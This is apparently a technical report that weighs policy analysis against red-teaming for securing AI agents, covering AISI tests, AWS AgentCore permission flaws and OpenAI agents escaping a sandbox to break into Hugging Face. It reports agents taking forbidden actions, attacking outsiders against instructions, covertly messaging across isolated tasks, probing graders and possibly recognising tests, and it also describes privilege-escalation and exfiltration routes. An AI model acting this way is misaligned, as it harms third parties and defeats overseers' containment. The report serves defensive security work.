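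Altogether, 8.2% of the runs included unsanctioned actions. That figure describes none of the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, which makes it possible to separate the results:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
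| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

A company that relied on the pooled rate would underestimate the danger by more than half if it planned to use Mythos 5, and overestimate it almost threefold if it planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol. The pooled rate also depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models. If AISI had run all seven equally often and each had behaved as in the table, the pooled rate would have been 3.4%.

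The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence. If AISI divided the 44 runs about evenly, each of those models had around nine. A model as prone to such actions as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs.

Even the rate for Mythos 5 is less reliable than it looks. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort, so the count overstates how often agents started taking unsanctioned actions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent publicly left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and agents in later runs found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that there was no solution within the rules, although agents in other runs took unsanctioned actions even with a correct description.

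### How the rate changes between models

To see whether the behaviour was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent works on a security challenge after several failed attempts and has an opportunity to attack an uninvolved outsider. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report how often eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code:

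| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The 60% for Mythos 5 is much higher than the 21% in the original test, presumably in part because AISI designed every scenario around this temptation. The differences between versions are more informative. A company that tested its agent with Mythos 5 and then moved to Mythos 5.1 would greatly overestimate the risk, while one that tested with GPT-5.5 and moved to GPT-6 Astra would underestimate it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI found the increase in GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release.

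The low rates for newer Anthropic models may not mean that those models are safer. Their written reasoning often included the suggestion that the task might be a test of alignment, meaning whether the model stays within the limits it has been given. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% might not carry over to a setting it took to be real. The 3/*n* rule assumes that test runs and deployed runs come from the same distribution. That assumption may not hold if the agent can tell them apart, however many runs the testers do.

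### What only a running agent reveals

AISI replayed the July incident with simulated tools, letting agents continue the attack from a summary of their earlier work. It edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that doing so would harm a real person. When AISI also added a section stating that the agent must not attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Nobody could have predicted this behavior from the agent's permissions or routes, or by asking the model.

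Running an agent can also expose flaws that nobody has put into a model of the system. For example, an agent may discover that the package server does more than hand out stored files, much as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 incident covered in a later section.

A red team can also show that a whole chain of steps works. To steal payroll data through the invoice assistant, an attacker needs it to follow the e-mail's instructions, submit a program that runs correctly, receive the output and send it to the attacker. Static analysis establishes that the configuration permits each step, but not whether an attacker would get through all of them once in ten tries or once in a million. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, answer the same kind of question about cloud accounts.

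### When nothing happens

Now suppose the testers send the assistant 3,000 hostile e-mails and no payroll file leaks. There may be no path to payroll. Or the path may be open and the model may have ignored the e-mails, in which case the next model might follow them. Or the assistant may have tried to follow them and failed because of a bug in the program it wrote.

AISI's simulations contain a clear example. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly gave the reason that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as an attack being too hard to carry out. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models of the second kind might attack more often where attacking is easier. (The evidence is the models' own written reasoning, which may not be accurate.)

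The testers may also have used the wrong attacks. PromptArmor, a security company, says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, that model would have had a perfect score on every earlier benchmark.

An attack may also have worked without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its models had gained access to real outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of records in which the models also had internet access, which later turned out to contain a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

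A company can learn more from a failed attack by recording how far it went. Järviniemi and colleagues scored five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code, and found that every model often reached the first. The invoice assistant's testers could count every run in which it submitted a program that tried to open a payroll file, even if the program crashed.

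## What has each method caught and missed in cloud practice?

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running AI agents, allows an unusually complete comparison of the two methods because researchers have both read the policies AWS supplied with it and attacked live agents running under those policies.

### An agent with access to every other agent

Developers can put an agent on AgentCore with a command-line program called the starter toolkit. The agent needs a role, and unless the developer names an existing one, the toolkit creates it. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock*, which appeared in April 2026, examines these automatic roles. (Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security company.) The policy could have listed the agent's own resources, but it had wildcards instead:

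| Permission | Covers | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write memory | Every agent's memory in the account | Read other agents' conversations or plant false ones |
| Use code interpreters | Every interpreter in the account | Run programs under each interpreter's own role |
| Download container images | Every image in the account | Read other agents' source code and settings |
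| Call agents | Every agent in the account | Give tasks to an agent with more access |

An agent's memory here means its stored past conversations. A container image is a package that holds a program and the files it needs to run.

All of this is visible in the policy. If an engineer runs the permissiveness test with a bound that lets the agent read only its own memory, the test immediately fails, and the counterexample is one agent's request for another's memory. A simple search for wildcards would also have found the problem.

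It is harder to tell from the policy how much the memory permission matters. A request has to include the memory's identifier, which in Unit 42's example ends in ten random-looking letters. If the endings contain only letters, there are 52¹⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹⁷, and an attacker trying a thousand a second would need millions of years to try them all. An engineer with a long list of findings might reasonably have given this one low priority.

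Unit 42 then tested the obstacle on live agents. Using one agent's role, the researchers downloaded another agent's image and found the memory identifier in one of its files. The permission to download images therefore made the permission to read memories usable. Analyzing the policies could not have predicted this, because no policy records what an image's files contain.

A pessimistic analysis that assumes the attacker knows which resources exist, as Shevrin and Margalit's program does, would still have reached the right answer. An analyst who tried to be more realistic by treating the identifier as a password would have wrongly concluded that the memories were safe.

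Unit 42's published demonstration goes only as far as obtaining the identifier. The policy would then let the role read or alter the memory, but the demonstration does not show that step. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes a security vendor's repeatable version of the attack, with a malicious agent and a victim agent in the same account.

Access to code interpreters is harder to judge from a demonstration, because the danger depends on what each interpreter's role allows. If the invoice company had deployed its assistant with the toolkit, the assistant could have submitted programs to every interpreter in the account, including any that other teams set up months later. A red team working on the assistant's first day could not have tested those later interpreters, although the wildcard already covered them.

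### What AWS changed

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation, and its security team said the automatic roles "should never be used in a production system". SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* treats the case as a failure of AWS's permission design that no single patch would fix.

The toolkit created the agent's memory and image repository itself, so it could have named them in the policy instead of using wildcards. Broad permissions make it easier to get a first agent working, when the developer may not yet know what it will need, but that is a weak reason for these wildcards. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, a guide to the toolkit, shows how to limit image downloads to one repository, but presents this as a step to take before production.

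The guide now recommends a newer program, the AgentCore CLI. AWS gives a similar warning that the policies this program creates are for development and testing. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gives no access to memories or code interpreters, but it still allows the agent to download any image in the same account and region. A developer who copies the role unchanged gives the agent access to other agents' source code and any identifiers or keys stored in the images.

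A warning helps only if developers act on it. The company could instead run the permissiveness test on every new role before deployment, which would catch the wildcards no matter which program generated them.

### From a chat message to the whole account

Unit 42 began with an agent the attacker already controlled. In October 2026, the security company Zenity published a way to gain that control from outside. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that anyone who could chat with one publicly reachable AgentCore agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including source code, private conversations, memories and stored keys.

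Cornelißen points out that only the first step was new, and that cloud teams had known the rest of the pattern for years. That first step needed red-teaming, because whether a chat message could extract the credentials depended on the model and the software around it. Formal verification could have covered the rest, because the policy determined what the credentials could reach and anyone could have computed this in advance. A red team that knew nothing about the policy might have reported a leak from one agent and stopped there.

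The first step has been harder since February 2026. According to Zenity, AWS narrowed the default role sometime between June and the end of September, at least six months after Unit 42's report. AWS does not consider the attack a vulnerability. That view has some basis, since the credentials did only what the policy allowed, but customers who used the default role did not write that policy.

AWS has since previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) describes a companion product, Greenlight, that applies automated reasoning to agents' permissions. A separate identity helps only if its policy is narrow. The toolkit already gave an agent its own role, but the role's wildcards made its policy too broad.

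### How much do policy scanners find?

AgentCore's wildcards were easy to see. Many escalation routes are less obvious, and security engineers look for them with free scanners that compare an account's permissions with known techniques. *IAM Vulnerable*, from the penetration-testing company Bishop Fox, can be used to test these scanners. It sets up an AWS account with deliberate weaknesses (31 in 2021), each allowing a different kind of escalation.

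Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate*, a tool released in July 2022, came with a test of three scanners on those 31 routes. Unit 42 ran the scanners, closed the routes that PMapper had found by adding deny statements, and ran the scanners again:

| Scanner | Routes found | False alarms after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 24 (77%) | 0 |
| Pacu | 21 (68%) | 0 |
| Cloudsplaining | 19 (61%) | 14 |

PMapper, which searches a graph of roles, and Pacu missed different routes, but together they found 29 of the 31. All three scanners missed the other two. One involves permission to send a login key to a running machine, and the other involves permission to create a link into a data scientist's notebook.

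Using one scanner both to find problems and to confirm repairs is risky because it can miss the same problems twice. In the second run, after the fixes, PMapper reported no escalation routes, but seven of the original 31 were still open, the same seven it had missed the first time. An engineer who had only PMapper's report would have thought the account was clean.

### Why reading one policy at a time fails

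Cloudsplaining raised its 14 false alarms because it evaluated each policy separately. It found the old policy that allowed a dangerous action but didn't account for the new one that denied it.

The same habit also hides real routes. In one example from Bishop Fox, a person launches a machine that runs under a more powerful role, which requires one permission to start machines and another to hand them a role. If the permissions come from different policies, neither policy looks dangerous alone, but a person with both can escalate. In Bishop Fox's 2021 comparison, PMapper and Pacu combined a user's policies before looking for routes, while Cloudsplaining and a fourth scanner, AWSPX, did not.

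A scanner that combines all of one user's policies can still miss access gained through a chain of roles. Suppose a role can make itself an administrator, and two employees, Alice and Bob, can act as that role. Pacu would report the role but not Alice or Bob, while PMapper and AWSPX could follow the extra step. Any scanner that doesn't connect the two roles in the invoice assistant's path to payroll would likewise miss that path.

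None of the four scanners fully handled conditions, such as a rule that a request must come from a certain address. Bishop Fox considers these the hardest part for a tool outside AWS, partly because the tool can't determine where a future request will come from. A solver avoids this problem by treating the address as unknown, but this causes some false alarms.

### A newer comparison, and its author's interest

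haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) tested five scanners on a larger collection. Its author wrote the scanner that came first, cloud-audit, and says so at the top. Of the 57 routes, 25 came from cloud-audit's own catalogue, so the overall score mostly shows that the scanner finds what its author designed it to find. The other 32 came from Bishop Fox:

| Scanner | All 57 routes | The 32 from Bishop Fox |
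|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 | 28 |
| Prowler | 37 | 31 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 20 |
| PMapper | 19 | 14 |
| CloudFox | 4 | 1 |

Prowler found the most neutral routes, missing only a chain of three roles that PMapper and CloudFox both found. It reports which policies are dangerous but not who can use them, so it is thorough on single permissions and weak on chains. Its 97% score would therefore be a poor guide for an engineer worried about an agent that acts through other services. CloudFox's low score means little, because it is meant to list resources for a penetration tester to examine by hand.

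PMapper gave unexpectedly different results in tests by Unit 42 in 2022 and haitmg.pl in 2026, though both used version 1.1.5. Of the 32 routes in haitmg.pl's test, 31 correspond to routes in Unit 42's. PMapper found 24 of those 31 in the first test but only 14 in the second. The results differ on 12 routes, including several basic ones such as attaching a new policy to a user.

The program hadn't changed, so the difference must come from how the testers set up the account, ran the scanner or read its output. haitmg.pl matched names in each scanner's output against the list of routes, and at first credited CloudFox with 36 routes, later corrected to 4. It warns that similar errors may remain and advises readers to check the results by hand. Unit 42 had an interest in PMapper's result, since IAM-Deescalate can repair only what PMapper finds and so shares its 77% score. An engineer would do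 better to plant a few known routes in a test account and see which ones the company's own scanner reports.

### Where scanners' lists come from

All these percentages are shares of known routes. Datadog Security Labs notes that some open-source scanners fall behind because nobody maintains them, and others because their developers haven't seen the latest research.

New entries in a catalogue of escalation routes usually start with someone trying an attack. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) describes how the company used live attacks to check its own catalogue. For each route, the team built a deliberately vulnerable setup and wrote a script that carried out the whole attack, so that the catalogue would contain no routes that fail in practice. The collection has grown to more than 100 setups, including chains and routes from one AWS account to another. In one setup, a role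 can open a storage bucket, and a starting user and two other roles can reach that role in a few steps. A check of direct access would find only one of the four identities that can read the bucket.

Scanners have the opposite problem with ordinary excess permissions, which are so common that a company can't treat every finding as urgent. Unit 42 reports that 99% of more than 680,000 identities analysed at 200 organisations had more permissions than they should. Demonstrated attacks, like the one on AgentCore's memories, help a company decide what to fix first.

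### Capital One

The 2019 breach of the American bank Capital One shows what can happen when nobody connects an outside weakness to an excessive permission. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) gives the prosecutors' account. The attacker wrote programs that scanned servers rented from a cloud provider for misconfigured *web application firewalls*, which filter the requests that reach a website. The misconfigured firewalls let outside commands reach the server and run there, and the attacker used such commands to get the credentials of roles belonging to the firewalls' owners. Those roles could list and copy the owners' storage buckets.

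At Capital One, the attacker copied data on about 100 million credit card applicants. The indictment alleges thefts from more than 30 organisations in all. The Record reports that Capital One was fined $80 million in August 2020.

An analysis of the AWS policies would have shown that the role could list and copy the buckets, but not that outsiders could use the role. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), the firewall was an open-source program called ModSecurity, and the bank had misconfigured it. AWS's policy and network tools don't read the settings of programs that customers install. They would have reported an open path from the internet to the firewall, which a public website needs.

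As with the invoice company's package server, the analyst must choose what to assume about the firewall. The path from the internet ends there if the firewall is assumed only to filter requests, but it continues through the firewall's role to the credit-card applications if the analyst assumes that an attacker might control the firewall. The second assumption is too pessimistic for a firewall that works properly, but it would have led the analyst to ask why a firewall needs to copy customer data. A narrower role would have limited the theft even if nobody had discovered the misconfiguration.

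Testing could have found the misconfiguration directly. Krebs on Security reports that the attacker's methods had been well understood for years, so a penetration tester could have tried them. The attacker's scanning was in effect a crude test of many AWS customers at once, and it required no model of their networks. But a test that stopped after obtaining the credentials would not have shown how much data was exposed. To learn that, the tester would have had to read the role's policy or try every bucket.

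AWS launched Access Analyzer a few months after the breach became public. The original version probably wouldn't have reported this path, because it looked for resources shared with outsiders, and here the access belonged to the bank's own role.

### Flaws in the provider's software

A customer can check every policy and still be exposed to outsiders if the cloud provider's software has a flaw. releasealert.dev's *aws/bedrock-agentcore-starter-toolkit* lists such a flaw in the AgentCore toolkit. Versions before 0.1.13 did not verify who owned a storage bucket used in building an agent, so a remote attacker might have been able to insert code into the build, which AgentCore would then have run as part of the customer's agent. The flaw affects customers who used those versions to build agents after 24 September 2025.

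The sample policy in the toolkit's guide allows the build to fetch source code from one bucket, identified by name. A solver would correctly prove that the build can't fetch code from a bucket with any other name. But the policy has no condition about who owns the bucket, so the proof doesn't show whether the code comes from the customer or from somebody else, which the toolkit was supposed to check.

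Ordinary tests would have missed this as well. In a normal trial run, the bucket belongs to the customer, the build succeeds, and the agent behaves as expected. Sending the agent hostile messages wouldn't help either, because the attack happens before the agent starts. Finding it required reading the toolkit's code or testing a build in which the bucket belonged to another account.

Flaws can also turn up in the software that runs next to the model. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports two vulnerabilities in AgentCore's software development kit, the code library developers use to build agents. The flaws could have let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials. Permissions and routes would look the same with or without them. But an engineer can compute the potential damage beforehand by working out what an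 attacker could do with the agent's credentials.

For the invoice assistant, this is a reason to run the analysis twice, first assuming that the code-execution service works correctly and then assuming that an attacker controls it and has its role's credentials. If payroll is unreachable in both runs, a bug in the service's software won't expose payroll through those permissions. If payroll is unreachable only in the first, the company is relying on the provider to have made no mistakes.

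### The Drift tokens

A company can also lose control of its credentials through a supplier. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many connected it to their sales records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift access tokens to copy data from those companies' systems.

The attackers used the chat agent's tokens themselves and didn't need to persuade the agent to do anything, so a red team could have sent Drift hostile messages for months without learning anything about this risk. A customer could have computed what the token allowed, and the result would have applied to a thief as well as to the agent. Analyzing the customer's own configuration can show whether the token covers more records than the agent needs, and whether it works from any network address or only from the supplier's, but it can't show that the supplier is about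 to lose the token.

### Filters that departed from their rules

Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the startup AIR found that code in Vercel's sandbox could pass data to a forbidden server through an approved one. Unit 42 had earlier bypassed the restrictions on AgentCore's code interpreter through the system that looks up internet addresses. Even a correct proof based on either sandbox's written rules would have been wrong about what could get out. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which the next section covers, also began in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

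### The cases side by side

| Case | Configuration analysis shows | Configuration analysis misses | Attack tests could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore's default roles | One agent may use every other agent's resources | The images contain the memory identifiers | Resources that other teams add later |
| Zenity's chat message | How far the agent's credentials go | One message is enough to obtain them | Agents beyond the first one attacked |
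| Capital One | The firewall's role may copy customer data | The firewall runs outsiders' commands | How many buckets the role can open |
| AgentCore's build flaw | The build fetches code from a named bucket | The toolkit doesn't check who owns it | The flaw itself, if the tester owns the bucket |
| Drift tokens | What each token can read | The supplier loses the tokens | The same loss, if testers attack only the chat agent |
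| Sandbox filters | Which connections the rules forbid | The filter lets some data out anyway | Any channel that nobody tries |

Published cases are a biased sample, so counting the rows can't establish which method is better. Researchers publish when an attack works, and criminals' successes come out in court. A company that uses a scanner to find and close a route to its payroll has no reason to announce it. The financial institution that let Shevrin and Margalit describe the routes in its unreleased policies is a rare exception. Most failed attack tests also go unpublished, so we can't tell from these cases how often red teams miss a path that exists.

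The people who publish findings often have something to sell. Palo Alto Networks sells tools that look for excessive permissions in agents, and its article on AgentCore recommends them. This affects which problems researchers look for and write about, but it doesn't make the findings wrong, and AWS accepted that the roles were too broad for production.

Configuration analysis also looks more useful in hindsight. Once investigators know which role a thief used, anyone can see that the role was too powerful. Before the theft, a scanner's report would have listed it as one of perhaps thousands of excessive permissions.

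## Why did a sandbox without direct internet access fail in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the agents in the UK institute's test, they had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package server that was connected to the internet. The invoice assistant's network has the same layout.

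Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the network, the flaws and the repairs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine its safeguards or repairs, so most of what follows about the configuration relies on OpenAI's own account.

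### What the sandboxes could connect to

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and turned off the misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

Agents often need to install software. OpenAI didn't want sandboxes to contact public registries, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the server had internet access only so that it could fetch packages. Many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

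OpenAI wanted to keep these agents off the internet and to prevent agents on separate tasks from communicating. Both restrictions depended on what the package server would do for a client.

### From the first note to the break-in

On 8 May, an agent in training needed files it couldn't download for a spreadsheet task. It tried and failed to make the package server fetch them. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because the shared credential let every agent write files that the others could read.

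On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to make it send internet requests for them. (OpenAI's timeline gives both 26 May and 4 June as the date of the first request to an arbitrary destination.) Around this time, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents used a different flaw to become administrators of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

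Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server late on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July and took the server offline. By the next day it had built a replacement, blocked the known flaws, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. Tests resumed on 7 July.

Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the new server, using a flaw nobody had known about. They also set up a new message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

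Many of these agents had tasks with no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden strings but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

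Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July while investigating an alert about its own systems.

### Credentials that no configuration lists

Once agents could reach the internet, they could also use any password or key left in public. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the credentials allowed changes to the platform, and posted them on the message board.

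The agents combined these credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software to obtain the company's production credentials, which gave access to cloud accounts, the private network and the internal messaging system. The agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

The incident affected more than Hugging Face's users. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four services. They used one as a relay, stored data in another and only read from the other two. They also took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and sent later traffic through it. The application required no login.

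No analysis of OpenAI's configuration could have listed these accounts, because strangers owned them and had exposed the credentials elsewhere. The invoice company could have the same problem if an employee once published a key to the payroll bucket by mistake. If the assistant can reach the internet, it might find the key and use it to open payroll, even if neither its own role nor the code service's role has access. An analyst can't estimate the chance of this from the company's policies, which is a good reason to forbid the open internet altogether instead of trying to list the harmful things on it.

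Some of OpenAI's other workloads had internet access by design, through a service that was supposed to control what they did. On 26 May, agents in one of these workloads found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository and then a relay of their own on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July attack. But the incident shows that a connection meant for looking things up may also let an agent change things, and an analysis that labels such a connection "read only" would be wrong.

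### What could an analysis have shown?

Nobody has published a reachability analysis of OpenAI's research environment, or the policies and firewall rules needed to do one, so the table below is a reconstruction from the two accounts.

| Step | What configuration analysis could have said | Assumption needed | What the running agents showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to internet, directly | Closed | The network controls enforce their rules | The controls refused a direct attempt on 9 July |
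| Sandbox to package server | Open, by design | The snapshot is accurate | Agents used this connection throughout |
| Package server to internet | Open, by design | The snapshot is accurate | The server could reach sites that were not package registries |
| Sandbox to internet through the server | Open | The server might relay any request | It did from 26 May, and again from 8 July |
| One agent to another | Open | Agents with the shared credential can write files and read each other's | Agents left notes from 12 May |
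| Sandbox to control of the server | Possible | The server has a flaw nobody has found | Agents took control on 26 June and 13 July |
| Internet to Hugging Face accounts | Nothing | Usable credentials are lying in public | Agents found 14 |
| Hugging Face accounts to its production servers | Nothing | Hugging Face's software has flaws too | Agents ran commands on 41 servers |

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then went through the package server instead. A proof that the sandbox had no direct route to the internet would have been correct before, during and after the incident.

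An analyst could have found the indirect route without knowing about any flaw, by assuming that OpenAI's server might make any connection its firewall allowed. This is the most pessimistic of the three assumptions about the invoice company's server. OpenAI expected its own server only to fetch packages for a visitor.

The first outside site that agents reached on 8 July was a public bug-tracking page, which suggests that the package server could connect to far more than package registries. An analyst could have listed the destinations the firewall permitted and asked why a package server needed them. A shorter list would have helped, but might not have closed the route completely. Later in the attack, agents published files through somebody else's account at an outside storage service and had the package server fetch them. Agents could bring in files the same way through any permitted registry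 that accepts uploads from strangers.

A fair objection is that OpenAI had set up both connections, so it already knew about them and didn't need a solver to see that together they formed a path to the internet. A pessimistic analysis would also have flagged every sandbox that could install packages, and a team that needed packages might have accepted the finding and carried on. The analysis would have prevented the incident only if it had led somebody to remove or severely restrict the server's internet access.

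The first message board would have been easier to predict by analysis than the July one. The shared credential was enough to break the rule that agents should not communicate, so an engineer could have found the problem by checking what the credential allowed. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could leave messages on the July board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, because the software was not designed to stop its users from communicating. An analyst would have had to know this about the product.

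The agents also changed the configuration as they went. They created administrator accounts on the package server in June. On 19 July, they used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud network, which could have exposed part of its internal research systems to traffic from the internet. An analysis of the network as it stood that morning would not have covered these entry points. To anticipate them, the analyst would have needed to include permissions to change the network, as Shevrin and Margalit's program does for roles and policies.

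In another case, a much simpler mistake gave some of OpenAI's models internet access at Irregular, a company that runs security tests for OpenAI. OpenAI reports that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. An ordinary reachability check could probably have found this without assuming any hidden flaws.

### Six weeks of warning

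By 26 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had reached the internet from a sandbox.

The agents had in effect carried out an unplanned red-team exercise, but OpenAI states that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They dealt with the compromised server but not with the way out of the sandbox that the agents had demonstrated.

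OpenAI also writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand, without describing the tests. Short or small tests could easily have missed the problem. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and find the message board. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the board, or 6% at most. If each agent had independently had a 6% chance of joining, a test with ten agents would more likely than not have included none that joined. The agents in fact influenced one another, so a test with a few isolated agents might have been even less informative.

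An expert told Scientific American that the agents stood out for their ability to combine several flaws and keep going, though they did not invent a wholly new kind of hacking. A tester who examined each flaw separately, or gave up after the first refusal, would not have reproduced this behavior.

### One flaw repaired, the connection still open

The repairs of 5 and 6 July addressed particular ways of misusing the package server but left it connected to both the sandboxes and the internet.

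At first the repairs appeared to work. According to OpenAI's timeline, three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new server all failed. But three failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%, by the method in the section on red-teaming. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents reached the internet just after midnight.

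Static analysis would have been useful at this point. If an engineer had used it on 4 July to check whether a sandbox could reach the internet, assuming the package server made any connection its firewall allowed, the answer would have been yes. It would still have been yes on 7 July, after the repairs, because nothing OpenAI has described changed the server's route out. The two results would have shown that safety depended on the new server having no undiscovered flaw of the same kind, when the old one had just turned out to have at least two serious flaws.

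On 20 July, OpenAI first denied all outbound network access to the research workloads, then removed the package server from their environment. These changes close the route in the configuration, so agents can't reopen it by finding another flaw in the package server.

Removing a connection has drawbacks, which help explain why OpenAI didn't do it sooner. Agents that can't install software can't do many realistic tasks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes the wider security work as expensive and says it delayed research. The invoice company would have an easier choice, because its assistant probably needs only a few packages.

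### OpenAI's conclusion and its changes

According to the technical report, blocking direct internet access was not enough because shared services and other systems "may provide transitive paths outside the intended environment".

OpenAI announced several changes in August:

- High-risk workloads may have neither direct nor transitive internet access. Some may use a service that holds stored copies of web content.
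- Two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines, restrict each high-risk workload.
- Workloads and compromised services should be unable to change their own network boundaries.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.
- AI agents will regularly attack the environment to test whether its security invariants still hold.

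OpenAI designed the network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. An engineer can check this kind of requirement by assuming each service in turn is hostile, as a later section describes.

The service with stored web content needs the same scrutiny as the package server, because OpenAI's report says other workloads can use it for live fetching in some cases. If high-risk workloads share a copy of the service with those workloads, that copy has a route to the internet, and a single flaw in it could again give high-risk workloads access. The report doesn't specify whether OpenAI runs separate copies, which might avoid the problem.

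The technical report also warns against establishing invariants once and then relying on them, since several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. Its remedy is continuous red-teaming by AI agents. It announces no plan to use the configuration to compute what an agent can reach after each change, although that would be a direct way to find a new connection before an agent does.

Agents escaped a sandbox again in September, despite the August upgrades, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the address-lookup system that Unit 42 had also used against AWS's code interpreter. An analysis that followed only ordinary connections could miss this route, because an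 address lookup can itself exchange small amounts of data with an outside machine.

In October, OpenAI went further and said its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments and a large red-teaming effort in which the company's strongest models attacked the boundaries. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

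## Can analysis catch harm done with access the agent is meant to have?

Suppose the invoice company has closed all the paths described so far. The code service can read only invoices, and the package server has no route to the internet. A stranger then e-mails the assistant, and the assistant replies with twenty suppliers' invoices. It has permission to read invoices and send e-mail, so both steps are allowed. An analysis of the two existing invariants would find no violation, because one concerns payroll and the other doesn't cover e-mail.

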